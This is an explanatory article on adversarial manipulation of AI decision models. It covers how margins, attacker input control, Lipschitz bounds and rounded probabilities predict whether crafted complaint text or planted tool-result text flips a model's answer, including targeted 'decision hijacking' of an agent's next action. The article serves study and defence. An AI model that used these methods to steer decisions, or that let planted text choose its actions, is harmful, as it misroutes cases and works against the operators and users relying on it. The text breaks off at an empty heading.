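# Adversarial manipulation of learned decision models: how decision margin and input control predict success

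## What decision models are and how they are attacked

A decision model is a machine-learning model that takes a case as input and returns one answer from a set that its operator fixed in advance, usually with a probability for each answer. Companies use such models to route support tickets, catch spam, label contract clauses and choose the next step of an AI agent. Outsiders write much of the input. An outsider with a stake in the outcome can word their part of the case so that the model returns a wrong but permitted answer. The margin and input control should help predict whether this works. The margin is how far the current answer leads a rival answer. Input control is which parts of the input the attacker can write and how much of the input those parts make up.

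Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* describes a task in which a model sorts complaints that consumers sent to a US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The model has to place each complaint under one of seven headings: mortgages, student loans, credit cards, bank accounts, money transfers, debt collection or credit reporting. A bank could use a similar model to send complaints to its teams, with a different team handling each heading. The bank would write the question put to the model and the list of teams, and the customer would write the complaint. A customer who preferred a team other than the right one, perhaps because it pays refunds more readily, could influence the model's choice only through the text of the complaint.

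### The interface and the products

Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, write the model down as a function:

f(x, q, A) = (â, p)

Here x is the evidence (the complaint and anything else in the record), q is the question, and A is the answer menu, the finite list of permitted answers. The function returns an answer â from A and a probability p(a) for every option a in A, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For the bank, A has seven options.

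A decision model can report a confidence value separate from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. In an example from TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains of paying twice for one order, and the model gives the billing department a probability of 0.95 and reports a confidence of 0.93. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* also lists a confidence value next to the probabilities, so a study that reports "confidence" may not mean the largest probability. Operators often set a confidence threshold on such a number, so that software acts on answers above it and a person reviews the rest.

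The product category is only weeks old. TypeSafe AI, a start-up, released a model called Jev in mid-September 2026. Its founder, Almeida (2026), describes it in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". Six more companies followed within three weeks, by AI Central's count in *The Decision Engine*. OpenAI previewed its Decisions API on 29 September and made it generally available on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). The same article reports that in the week to 21 October, two Jev models ranked first and second by requests among the decision models on OpenRouter, which resells access to many AI models. Cloudflare announced clef and the smaller clef-flash on 1 October in *Introducing Clef* (2026). It has since added clef-omni, which takes audio and video as well as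 text and images, according to its *Workers AI Changelog*.

Birur and colleagues tested seven systems in their 28 October paper, counting Jev 1.13 and its successor 1.14 separately. The last column shows how finely each system reports its probabilities, which affects how much someone can learn from them.

| Model | Maker | How an operator gets it | Decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 and 1.14 | TypeSafe AI | hosted | 2 |
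| GPT-6 Luna, through the Decisions API | OpenAI | hosted | 2 |
| clef | Cloudflare | hosted; weights also public | 4 |
| Strands Decider 2B | Amazon Web Services | public weights, runs locally | 4 |
| decider-4b | Mapika | public weights, runs locally | 4 |
| GLiNER2.5-Decide | Fastino Labs | runs locally | 4 |

Decision models differ a good deal internally. AI Central reports that Amazon replaced the text-generating part of a small language model with a scoring component of roughly one million parameters. GLiNER2.5 is an encoder, a network designed to read text but not generate it. OpenAI serves a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, and restricts it to the caller's questions. The term "decision model" therefore describes an interface more than a design, and there is no strong reason to expect resistance to manipulation measured on one product to carry over to another.

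A decision model such as Clef scores every allowed answer in a single pass, and the program using it reads off the result. A chat model produces a string one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so a program that needs a decision from it has to ask for a label, find it in the reply and check that it is allowed. Working in a single pass makes decision models fast and cheap, which is most of their commercial appeal.

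Decision models also differ from earlier image and text classifiers. The developer of an older classifier chooses the categories before training, and adding a new one requires more training. With a decision model, the operator types in the categories with each request. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026) counts this as Jev's advantage over conventional classifiers, since it works on a wide range of topics without fine-tuning.

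This flexibility probably also makes decision models vulnerable. An image classifier receives a photograph only as pixels, which can't state which label is correct. A decision model receives the question, the options and the complaint as language, so the complaint can contain statements about the decision itself. An attacker can therefore change the apparent facts of the case or address the choice directly.

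### What a closed menu guarantees

Vendors present the closed menu as a safety feature, and within limits it is one. Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate" and never makes a type error. No complaint, however hostile, can make the bank's router insult another customer, print someone else's account details or invent an eighth team. The bank's software can parse every reply it receives.

But the guarantee is only that â is in A. If a complaint belongs with debt collection, six of the seven permitted answers are wrong, and all six would pass the check. The model returns the same "mortgage" whether its choice came from the customer's account of the facts or from a sentence the customer added to sway it. Birur and colleagues distinguish the form of a decision from its source. The menu fixes only the form, and the customer may well have determined the answer.

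Wu and Lim (2026) call the remaining risk "decision hijacking" in their paper of the same name. Their model chooses an AI agent's next action, and their attacker is a third party who has planted text in a tool result, such as an email the agent fetched. The agent is allowed to take every action the model can choose, but some of those actions go against what the user asked for. Tom's Hardware's launch coverage, *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, also noted that Jev can misclassify and can fall victim to adversarial attacks.

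The closed menu also prevents a decision model from remarking on a suspicious complaint or declining to answer, as a chat model could. According to TuttoTech, OpenAI advises developers to include a fallback such as "other". This helps with honest complaints that fit no other category, but "other" may be the answer an attacker wants.

The harm from a wrong answer depends on the task. *JevBreak* includes cases where complaints go to a queue and stall, a security tool labels working passwords as test values and ignores them, and restrictive contract clauses never reach a lawyer.

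### Logits, probabilities and the decision boundary

A classifier typically computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option before it produces an output. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. For example, a complaint might have logits of 3.0 for debt collection, 2.0 for credit reporting and 0 for each of the other five teams.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

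p(aᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of option aᵢ. Here exp(3.0) is about 20.1, exp(2.0) is about 7.4, and the other five options contribute 1 each, which makes a total of about 32.5. Debt collection therefore gets 20.1/32.5, or 0.62. Credit reporting gets 0.23 and each of the others about 0.03. The model returns debt collection because it has the largest probability.

The log-odds of one option against another are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For debt collection against credit reporting, that is ln(0.62/0.23), or about 1.0. This equals the difference between their logits, 3.0 − 2.0, because softmax divides by the same total to get both probabilities, and the total cancels in the ratio. An attacker who sees the probabilities can therefore work out the gap between two logits, up to rounding, even if the logits are hidden. An option whose probability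 is rounded to 0.00 gives no usable log-odds. The method works much the same whether or not a hosted model uses softmax internally, because the logarithms of any set of positive probabilities behave as logits would.

The decision boundary between two options is the set of inputs on which they tie for the lead, so the log-odds between them are zero. If a rewording of the complaint lowered the score for debt collection to 2.6 and raised the score for credit reporting to 2.6, each would have a probability of 0.42, and any further shift toward credit reporting would change the answer. The tied probabilities are below 0.5 because the other five teams have the rest. An attack changes the answer when it raises some rival's score relative to the leader's by more than the leader's original lead over that rival.

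For a yes/no question, the operator can set the decision boundary somewhere other than even odds. The writer at Understanding AI filters comments on a blog and acts on the label "spam" only when its probability is above 0.8. A comment that scores 0.98 has spam log-odds of ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, while the 0.8 cutoff corresponds to about 1.4. To get that comment past the filter, a spammer has to lower its log-odds by about 2.5, compared with 3.9 if the boundary were at even odds.

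Image classifiers use the same arithmetic. A classifier that chooses among a thousand labels computes a logit for each and returns the label with the largest, so its answer also depends on the two largest logits. Results about image classifiers, which researchers have attacked for far longer, are therefore relevant to a complaint router. The notion of a small change is harder to carry over, because researchers can cap how much each pixel changes but a single added sentence has no obvious size.

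### What attackers want, what they see and what they can spend

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. In the example above, an untargeted attacker only needs to close the log-odds gap of 1.0 between debt collection and credit reporting. A customer who wants to reach the mortgage team has to close a gap of 3.0 and also make the mortgage team score higher than credit reporting. When there are only two options, the two goals are the same.

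Targeted attacks fit most real motives better than untargeted ones. Someone who wants a leaked password to go unnoticed gains nothing if the security tool raises a different kind of alarm. Birur and colleagues therefore treat every wrong answer on every record as a separate target, for a total of 990 attacks on 240 records. Their most severe measure, full control, is the share of records on which an attacker could force each of the wrong answers in turn.

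Attackers also differ in what they can see. An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would move each logit. The weights of clef and Strands Decider are public, so an attacker could realistically have this access when an operator runs either model unmodified. An attacker with less access may get score feedback, which means sending inputs and receiving the probabilities. The attacker can then tell that an edit helped even when the answer stayed the same. An attacker who sees only the answer learns nothing until it changes. An attacker with the least access gets no reply to learn from and has to send one message blind.

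Birur and colleagues assume score feedback, and so do Wu and Lim in their strongest test. Birur and colleagues say that their attacker has only the capabilities that the subject of a decision has in practice, but score feedback seems to go beyond those. The probabilities go to the bank's software, and the customer sees at most which team writes back. A customer could open their own account with the same vendor and practise there, but they would have to guess how the bank worded its question and described its teams. Attack rates obtained with score feedback on the operator's exact question are therefore a better estimate of what a well-informed attacker could do than of what an ordinary complainant would manage.

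The two studies are stricter about input control. In each, the attacker can write in only one place, and the question, the menu and every other field stay fixed. The attacker-control fraction measures how much of the model's input is the attacker's text, which may be a small part or nearly all of it.

An attack's budget can limit the number of queries, the length of the added text or the kind of edit. Birur and colleagues allow up to 256 queries for each pair of record and target. Wu and Lim allow 24 new proposals after the initial attack and cap the text at 1,400 characters. JevOut, an earlier attack on Jev that Birur and colleagues describe, stops at 64 evaluations per decision and accepts only additions that read naturally and contain no explicit cue about which answer to select. An attack rate means little without these limits. Birur and colleagues warn against crediting the search method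 for differences between papers when the permitted edits and budgets also differ.

### When an attack counts as a success

Researchers count only attacks on clean-correct cases, which the model answered correctly before the attack. The targeted attack success rate is the share of these attacks after which the model returns the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose a router assigns 100 complaints to teams and gets 80 right. An attacker chooses a wrong team for each complaint, and after the attack the router returns that team for 24 of the 80 and 16 of the other 20. The success rate is 24 out of 80, or 30%. Using all 100 complaints would give 40%, but the router may have sent some of those 16 to the attacker's team even without the attack.

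Under this rule, two models are usually scored on different cases, because they rarely get the same ones right. A weaker model may be correct mainly on the easy complaints, where its lead is large, so it could look more robust under attack than a better model that also got the hard ones right. Comparisons between models are safest on the cases that both answered correctly.

A hosted model may return different probabilities each time it is called on the same input, so a single success could be luck and shouldn't count. Wu and Lim validate their strongest attack by requiring the model to give the answer the attacker wants in at least three of five fresh calls. Birur and colleagues confirm each success of their search with one new call.

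Finally, the correct answer has to be well defined, and it has to stay the same before and after an attack. A customer who sends in a different complaint, about a mortgage, has not attacked the model, because the mortgage team is now the right answer. Birur and colleagues add to the original evidence without altering it, so that a human reader would still give the original answer. The labels themselves are less certain. Snowflake points out that nobody independently validated the regulator's categories for its experiment, and that some complaints fit more than one. If a complaint about a debt collector's report to a credit bureau moves between the debt collection and credit reporting teams, the answer has changed, but it isn't clear that the model has made a mistake.

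## When an attack changes the decision

Let m be the clean margin: the margin in log-odds before the attacker has changed anything. Let S be the attainable shift, the largest fall in that margin that the attacker can cause with the control and budget available. The rival can catch up exactly when

S ≥ m

If S equals m, the attacker can force a tie at best, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines the decision. In the complaint router, debt collection leads credit reporting by 1.0. An attacker whose best wording lowers that lead by 0.8 fails, while one who can lower it by 1.2 succeeds.

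This flip condition follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it. It becomes a prediction only if someone can estimate S before running the attack. This is hard because S depends on how the model would respond to text that nobody has written yet, whereas m can be calculated from each answer if the model reports probabilities. Input control matters because it limits S. Someone who can write one short field in a long record has fewer ways to lower the margin than someone who writes nearly all of it.

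### A linear example

Suppose a model reads two numbers from a complaint: x₁ for how much it talks about debt collectors, and x₂ for how much it talks about credit reports. It has only two answers, and the log-odds of debt collection against credit reporting are

m(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂

A complaint with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5 has a margin of 3.0 − 2.0, or 1.0. The attacker may change each input they control by up to 0.2, and does best by lowering x₁ and raising x₂.

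| Attacker controls | Inputs after the attack | Attainable shift | Margin left | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both inputs | (0.8, 0.7) | 1.4 | −0.4 | flips |
| x₁ only | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.4 | stays |
| x₂ only | (1.0, 0.7) | 0.8 | 0.2 | stays |

The clean margin is 1.0 in every row, so the outcome depends only on input control. Each input is half of what the model receives, but controlling x₂ helps an attacker more because its weight is larger. The share of the input that an attacker controls is therefore only a rough guide to S.

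For a linear model, the attainable shift is the budget times a measure of the size of the weights. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, state the exact condition: a flip exists if and only if

ε‖w‖* ≥ |w·x|

where ε is the budget, w·x is the model's score and ‖w‖* is the "dual norm" of the weights. Which norm this is depends on how the budget limits the attacker. With a cap of 0.2 on each input, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, which gives the shift of 1.4. If the cap of 0.2 applied to the straight-line length of the whole change, the dual norm would be √(9 + 16) = 5 and the shift exactly 1.0, a tie. If it applied to the two changes added together, the attacker would spend everything on x₂ and get 0.8. The same budget of 0.2 can therefore produce a flip, a tie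 or a failure.

So far the attacker could move x₁ and x₂ freely, even if that turned the complaint into one that belongs with another team. Vilucchio and colleagues call an attack "consistent" if it leaves the true score unchanged. This requirement reduces how far the attacker can shift the margin. Suppose the right team depends only on x₁. A consistent attacker can then change only x₂, which shifts the margin by 0.8, too little to change the decision. If the right team depends on x₁ − x₂, the attacker has to change both inputs by the same amount. Raising each by 0.2 lowers the margin by only 0.2, because the model's weights of 3 and −4 nearly cancel. If the model's weights were proportional to those of the true score, no consistent attack could move the margin.

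A consistent attacker can therefore gain only from what the model weighs wrongly. In the router example, an attacker might write in the complaint that another team already owns the case. This has no bearing on which team should own it, so a perfect model would give it no weight. The definition is stricter than it needs to be, because an attacker only has to keep the right answer the same, which is easier than keeping the exact true score. The share of cases open to consistent attacks is thus a lower limit on the real exposure.

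### Nonlinear models and the Lipschitz bound

In a neural network, the effect of changing one part of the input depends on the other parts, so no fixed set of weights gives S. But it may be possible to limit how steeply the margin can fall. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by any distance d changes the output by at most L × d. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) loosely describes the constant as a bound on the slope.

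Applied to the margin, this means that an attacker who can move the input by at most ε gets a shift of at most Lε. The answer can't change as long as

ε < m / L

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, illustrate the result with a cone. The margin is shown as a height above the input, starting at m. Two lines with slopes L and −L run through the starting point, and the margin's curve has to stay between them. It therefore can't reach zero before the lower line does, at distance m/L. In the linear example, L is 7 when the budget caps the change to each input, so the safe distance is 1/7, or about 0.14 per input.

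For a linear model, this distance is exact. For a nonlinear model, an attack cannot change the decision if Lε is smaller than m, but it may or may not succeed if Lε is larger. The bound is more useful when L is close to the slopes an attacker can actually exploit, but L is often much larger.

The easiest way to get a constant for the margin is to add the constants for the two logits, but the sum can be larger than necessary if the logits rise and fall together. For example, if a longer complaint can raise both logits at a slope of 10 but their difference never changes faster than 1, the sum is 20 when a constant of 1 would be enough. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) avoid this in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* by bounding the difference directly.

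A single constant for all inputs also has to cover the steepest slope anywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko note that an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. Suppose the margin stays at 2.0 for every input within a distance of 1.0 and then falls with a slope of 50. The boundary is 1.04 away, but the bound gives only 2.0/50, or 0.04. Hein and Andriushchenko instead use the steepest slope within a radius R of the input. The guaranteed distance is then the smaller of R and m divided by this local constant, and they choose the R that makes it largest. In the example, R = 1.0 gives a guarantee of 1.0, close to the true distance of 1.04. In their experiments, on networks with one hidden layer, the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

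Lipschitz bounds can be even looser for deeper networks. When one function feeds into another, their Lipschitz constants multiply, as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) shows in its derivation for a whole model. Twenty layers that can each stretch a change threefold have a combined bound of 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. A change can reach that bound only if it leaves each layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) collects reports of such products exceeding the real constant by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. It also notes that there is no efficient way to compute the exact constant of an arbitrary network.

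Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, may have no finite Lipschitz constant. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the slope can grow without limit as the input grows. Researchers have built substitutes for attention that have a finite constant, but according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), nobody has yet certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition.

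Sampling gives tighter numbers but no guarantee. Weng and colleagues measure the slope at many random points near an input and use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope, but a steeper point could lie between the samples. An attack that lowers a margin by 0.9 proves that S is at least 0.9, while a Lipschitz bound proves that S is at most Lε. For a large language model, these two limits can be too far apart to give a useful estimate of S.

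Text also poses a more basic problem, because the bound requires a distance between inputs. A researcher can measure the distance between the vectors a model converts words into, but an attacker who appends a paragraph adds new vectors without moving the old ones. For decision models, the Lipschitz bound is probably more useful for explaining why margin should be weighed against sensitivity than for producing numbers.

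### Subtracting sensitivity from the margin

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives a version of the flip condition for reworded text. The attacker rephrases a sentence, and a separate reference model is used to check that the meaning stays close to the original. The reference model converts each text into a vector, and the budget η is the farthest the rewording may move that vector. The attacker looks for wordings that barely move the reference vector but change the classifier's score a lot.

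Near a given input x, they treat small changes of wording as a continuous quantity u. The classifier's internal representation then moves by J_M u and the reference vector by J_P u, where J_M and J_P are matrices of slopes. If w holds the weights that turn the representation into a score, the largest change in score per unit of budget is

σ(x) = √( wᵀ J_M (J_Pᵀ J_P)⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w )

The middle term makes wordings expensive if the reference model sees them as a change of meaning. The adjusted margin subtracts the worst that the attacker can do from the ordinary margin:

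adjusted margin = m − η σ(x)

If two complaints have margins m of 2.0 and 1.0 and local sensitivities σ(x) of 12 and 2, a budget η of 0.2 gives them adjusted margins of 2.0 − 0.2 × 12 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. Only the first complaint flips, even though its ordinary margin is larger. Dividing m by σ(x) gives the smallest budget at which each would flip, about 0.17 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measure the ordinary margin toward the correct label, so a case the model already gets wrong starts below zero. For cases the model gets right without an attack, a negative adjusted margin means the same as S > m, with ησ(x) as the estimate of S.

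Comparing ησ(x) with m gives only an estimate, because the slopes at one point describe a curve well only near that point. If r is the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes within the budget, a flip is certain when ησ(x) exceeds m + r and impossible when it falls below m − r. Between these values, the decision may or may not flip. The error grows roughly with the square of the budget, so doubling η makes this uncertain range about four times as wide.

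They tested the idea on FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. From 200 sentences they kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly, and 185 of these were usable in the test with real paraphrases. Each sentence typically had about 35 paraphrases. The ratio m/σ(x) separated sentences that at least one paraphrase within the median budget could flip from sentences that none could, with an AUC of 0.91. AUC here is the chance that the ratio ranks a random flippable sentence as more fragile than a random unflippable one, and guessing gives 0.5. Among sentences that did flip, the rank correlation between the ratio and the budget needed was 0.58.

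These figures are encouraging, but a true forecast would look worse, because the slopes came from the representations of the same paraphrases whose flips the ratio was used to predict. A defender trying to identify fragile cases in advance won't have the attacker's wordings. The paper also gives no AUC for the ordinary margin on the same sentences, so it isn't clear how much the sensitivity term added.

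The ratio ranks sentences better than it predicts exact budgets. Every sentence that flipped needed a larger budget than the formula predicted. At large budgets, the formula predicted that about 97% of sentences could be flipped, but the full set of paraphrases flipped about 39%. Part of the gap arises because the straight-line approximation overstates the shift. Another part arises because the paraphrases covered few of the changes that affect the score, so a failed search shows only that the attempted wordings don't work.

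Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also computed a cruder bound, which assumes that the worst rewording moves the representation straight toward the decision boundary. It typically overstated the possible shift by a factor of about 5 with real paraphrases and about 11 with an artificial blend of words. Most of the change a rewording makes to FinBERT's representation evidently has little effect on its answer.

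### Why raw margins and probability gaps mislead

Doubling all of the linear model's logits changes its weights to 6 and −8 and raises the complaint's margin from 1.0 to 2.0. The attainable shift with control of both inputs also doubles, from 1.4 to 2.8, so the answer still flips. The distance to the boundary stays at 1/7 per input, since 2/14 equals 1/7. The doubled model gives the same answer as the original on every possible input, so the same attacks succeed against both.

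The doubled model looks more confident, however. With two options, a margin of 1.0 in log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.73 and a margin of 2.0 to 0.88, so comparing raw margins would wrongly rank the doubled model as safer. Real models can differ in this way for reasons unrelated to attacks. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the usual training loss rewards ever larger differences between the correct logit and the others, and a model can increase those differences partly by scaling up all its logits. Comparisons between models should therefore divide each margin by the model's sensitivity or measure how well margins rank cases within each model. Even within one model, two cases with equal margins can differ in sensitivity, which the adjusted margin takes into account.

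The gap in probability between two options also understates how much further an attacker must shift the log-odds to reverse a more confident decision. For probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the gap is 0.10 and the log-odds are ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. For 0.93 and 0.07, the gap is 0.86 and the log-odds are 2.59. The gap is about 9 times as large in the second case, but the attacker has to shift the log-odds about 13 times as far.

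The discrepancy between the probability gap and the log-odds grows near certainty. Raising the probability from 0.93 to 0.99 widens the gap by 0.12 and adds 2.0 to the log-odds. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.61 widens the gap by the same amount but adds only 0.25 to the log-odds. An attacker therefore faces very different amounts of work for what looks like the same change in probability.

This also makes probabilities a misleading measure of an attack's progress. An edit that lowers the current answer's log-odds by 1.0 can reduce its probability from 0.55 to 0.31, which flips the decision. The same shift reduces a probability of 0.93 only to 0.83, so an operator watching probabilities might dismiss the edit as weak. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that probabilities can never move more than half as far as the logits, and near certainty they move much less.

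The probability gap between two options also depends on the other options available. In the seven-team router, debt collection had a probability of 0.62 and credit reporting 0.23, a gap of 0.39 with log-odds of 1.0. If the operator removed the other five teams and the two logits stayed the same, the probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46, but the attacker would still need to shift the log-odds by 1.0.

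### When the margin predicts anything

The table shows the margin left in four hypothetical cases after a weaker and a stronger attack. The clean margins are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 in log-odds, and we assume that each attack causes the same shift in every case. A negative number means the answer has flipped.

| Clean margin | After a shift of 1.5 | After a shift of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −5.5 |
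| 1 | −0.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −2 |

A shift of 1.5 flips the two decisions with the smallest margins and leaves the other two unchanged, so the margin is enough to predict every result. A shift of 6 flips all four, and a shift of 0.3 would flip none, so in those cases differences in margin don't help predict which attacks succeed. Margins separate successes from failures only when the shift an attacker can achieve lies within the range of the margins.

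When margin is only weakly related to success, the attacks may therefore be too weak to change even close decisions, or strong enough to change decisions with wide margins too. The overall success rate usually shows which. Birur and colleagues attacked seven models, and 99.4% of targeted attacks on the most vulnerable one succeeded, which leaves almost no failures for the margin to explain.

In practice, the shift an attacker can cause varies from case to case. Suppose there are two sets of four cases, each with margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and the attacker can cause a shift of 1.5 in one set and 6 in the other, perhaps because they write more of the input there. When the sets are pooled, cases with margins of 0.5 and 1 always flip, and cases with margins of 2 and 4 flip half the time. Margin still helps predict which cases flip, but less than it does in the set where the attacker has little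 control, where it predicts perfectly. Anyone testing margin as a predictor should therefore group cases by input control before pooling them.

Wu and Lim found that attacks succeeded in the 16 cases with the smallest margins and in two others, but they describe margin and attacker control as observed patterns, neither necessary nor sufficient for success. This is compatible with the flip condition, S ≥ m, which is both necessary and sufficient, because the attacker-control fraction is only a stand-in for S. A small share of well-placed text could produce a large shift.

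The same reasoning links margins to the overall success rate, which is the share of cases whose margin is no larger than their attainable shift. With a shift of 1.5 in the table, it is 2 out of 4. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study this share for two-class problems, measuring the margin as distance in the input. They call it the boundary susceptibility probability, meaning the chance that a random input has another input within the attack radius that gets the opposite label. They prove that a classifier's error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error without an attack by between half and all of the sum of this probability and the classifier's ordinary excess error. Security therefore depends on how many cases lie close to a boundary. An average margin can hide this, because a router that decides most complaints by a wide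 lead may still decide many by a very narrow one.

### Attacks with a chosen target

An attacker who wants a specific answer has to overcome the margin between the model's current answer and that one, which can be much larger than the margin to the runner-up. For targeted attacks, Weng and colleagues' guarantee uses the ratio of gap to Lipschitz constant for the target alone, instead of the smallest such ratio over all rivals. In the router, the margin is 3.0 for mortgages and 1.0 for credit reporting, but the two attacks would look equally hard in a study that related targeted success to the gap between the top two answers.

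The target also has to outscore the remaining options, which the same edit may raise too. Suppose a customer adds text about how a mortgage appears on a credit report, raising the mortgage logit from 0 to 3.5 and the credit reporting logit from 2.0 to 5.0. Mortgages now beat debt collection, which stays at 3.0, but the attack still fails because the complaint goes to credit reporting. *DecisionRobust* (2026) found this kind of miss on all six models in one of its tests, especially on tasks where the model returns a score. The attacks often produced a wrong score other than the one the attacker had specified.

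The runner-up isn't always the easiest target. Suppose one wrong answer trails by 1.0 in log-odds and can gain at most 2 per unit of budget, while another trails by 3.0 and can gain up to 10. With a budget of 0.4, the first can gain at most 0.8, which is too little to overtake the leading answer, but the second can gain up to 4.0, which is enough. Some answers may be more sensitive because convincing text in their favour is easier to write.

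Attack studies test different margins. According to Birur and colleagues, JevOut always targets the runner-up, the wrong answer with the highest probability before the attack. Their own attacks also target answers that start with much lower probabilities. Unless these less likely answers are unusually sensitive to attack, JevOut's choice of target should make its attacks easier, and its success rate would then overstate how often an attacker could get an answer they chose.

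## Measuring the margin of a decision

To use the flip condition, an operator has to estimate the margin. The method that takes the least compute is to call the model a few times and calculate an estimate from the probabilities it returns. Someone who has the weights can read the logits directly. Measuring how far the input has to move before the answer changes takes the most compute, because it requires a search for every case.

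### What reported probabilities show

The log-odds of the leading answer over a rival depend only on their two probabilities. The complaint router assigned 0.62 to debt collection and 0.23 to credit reporting, so the margin was 1.0. Models round the probabilities they report, and the same rounding error changes the log-odds far more near certainty than near even odds. The table shows the log-odds consistent with each reported probability when there are two options.

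| Reported probability of the leading answer | Log-odds, two decimals | Log-odds, four decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.14 to 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.18 to 5.29 | 4.59 to 4.60 |
| 1.00 | above 5.29 | above 9.90 |

A probability rounded to two decimals gives an accurate margin for close decisions but not for one-sided ones. This is tolerable if an attacker can shift the log-odds by only 1 or 2, because only close decisions are then at risk. If the attacker can shift them by around 5, an operator can't tell which of the decisions reported at 0.99 are safe.

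When a rival is reported at 0.00, we can calculate only a lower limit on the margin. If debt collection has 0.62 and mortgages 0.00, the unrounded values are at least 0.615 and at most 0.005, so the margin is at least ln(0.615/0.005), or 4.8. If the zero is replaced with some small number, that number can dominate the result. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) scored Jev by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, and got 1.133. Ten claims that Jev got wrong with full certainty made up 62% of this score. With 0.005 in place of each zero, the same predictions scored 0.544.

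Vendors don't always document how they round. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found no stated precision in TypeSafe's documentation and determined the two-decimal steps by measurement. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), 14.8% of Jev's probabilities on multiple-choice and scoring questions were exactly zero. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early studies of Jev, cites one that found no zeros in 2.4 million answers and a minimum of 0.01. The type of question or the version of the model may explain the difference. Operators should check their own setup, because a minimum of 0.01 may stand for a much smaller probability.

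Hosted models also vary between calls. When *JEV versus LLMs* replayed 1,000 identical requests, Jev chose the same answer in 98.0% of them but returned exactly the same probabilities in only 40.7%. Each option's probability moved by 0.012 on average. A move of that size would change the log-odds by about 0.05 at a probability near 0.5 and by 0.5 or more at 0.98, although probabilities that close to 1 probably move less.

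Averaging several calls reduces this noise and can undo part of the rounding. If a model's unrounded probability varies around 0.987, some calls return 0.98 and others 0.99, and the average over many calls is near 0.987. If every call returns 0.99, averaging adds no information, and the log-odds could still be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm is best, since a single 0.00 makes the logarithm undefined.

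Wu and Lim average five calls per case. They note that averaging over many cases can detect changes smaller than the 0.01 step, but can't recover a finer probability for a single call. Across three separate runs of five calls per case, the averages correlated above 0.998. Five calls therefore seem enough to rank cases, although a few large values can dominate a correlation when most probabilities are small.

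### Why the confidence field is not a margin

*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula for Jev's confidence field:

c = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p_max is the largest probability and K is the number of options. Confidence is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. A largest probability of 0.90 gives a confidence of 0.80 with two options and 0.88 with seven.

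The confidence formula does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread. In the seven-team router, a probability of 0.62 for debt collection gives a confidence of 0.56 whether credit reporting has 0.23 or the six other teams share the rest equally. The margin over the runner-up is 1.0 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, a difference an operator would miss by ranking the cases by confidence.

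Wu and Lim found that Jev's confidence was as much as 0.16 below its largest probability, so a confidence threshold of 0.8 is not equivalent to a threshold of 0.8 on the largest probability. *JEV versus LLMs* infers that Jev computes confidence before a final adjustment that makes the rounded probabilities add up to 1. Recomputing confidence from the returned probabilities may therefore give a slightly different value. Other vendors may define confidence differently.

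### The logit gap

An operator who has the weights can read the logits before any rounding. The gap between the top two logits is the margin in log-odds, and measuring it takes one run of the model.

When software reads an open language model's probabilities for the option labels, the results depend partly on how the labels are worded and ordered, so the gap between them may not reflect the case, even at full precision. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) corrects for these biases and measures the extra computation needed to average over several layouts of the options.

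Suppose debt collection leads by 1.0 when it comes first on the menu and by 0.2 when it comes last. An attacker has to overcome the margin for the order the operator actually uses, so the flip condition should use that margin rather than the average of 0.6. Comparing the two orders still shows that much of the 1.0 lead comes from menu position, and that a harmless reordering could remove most of it.

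### Distance to the decision boundary

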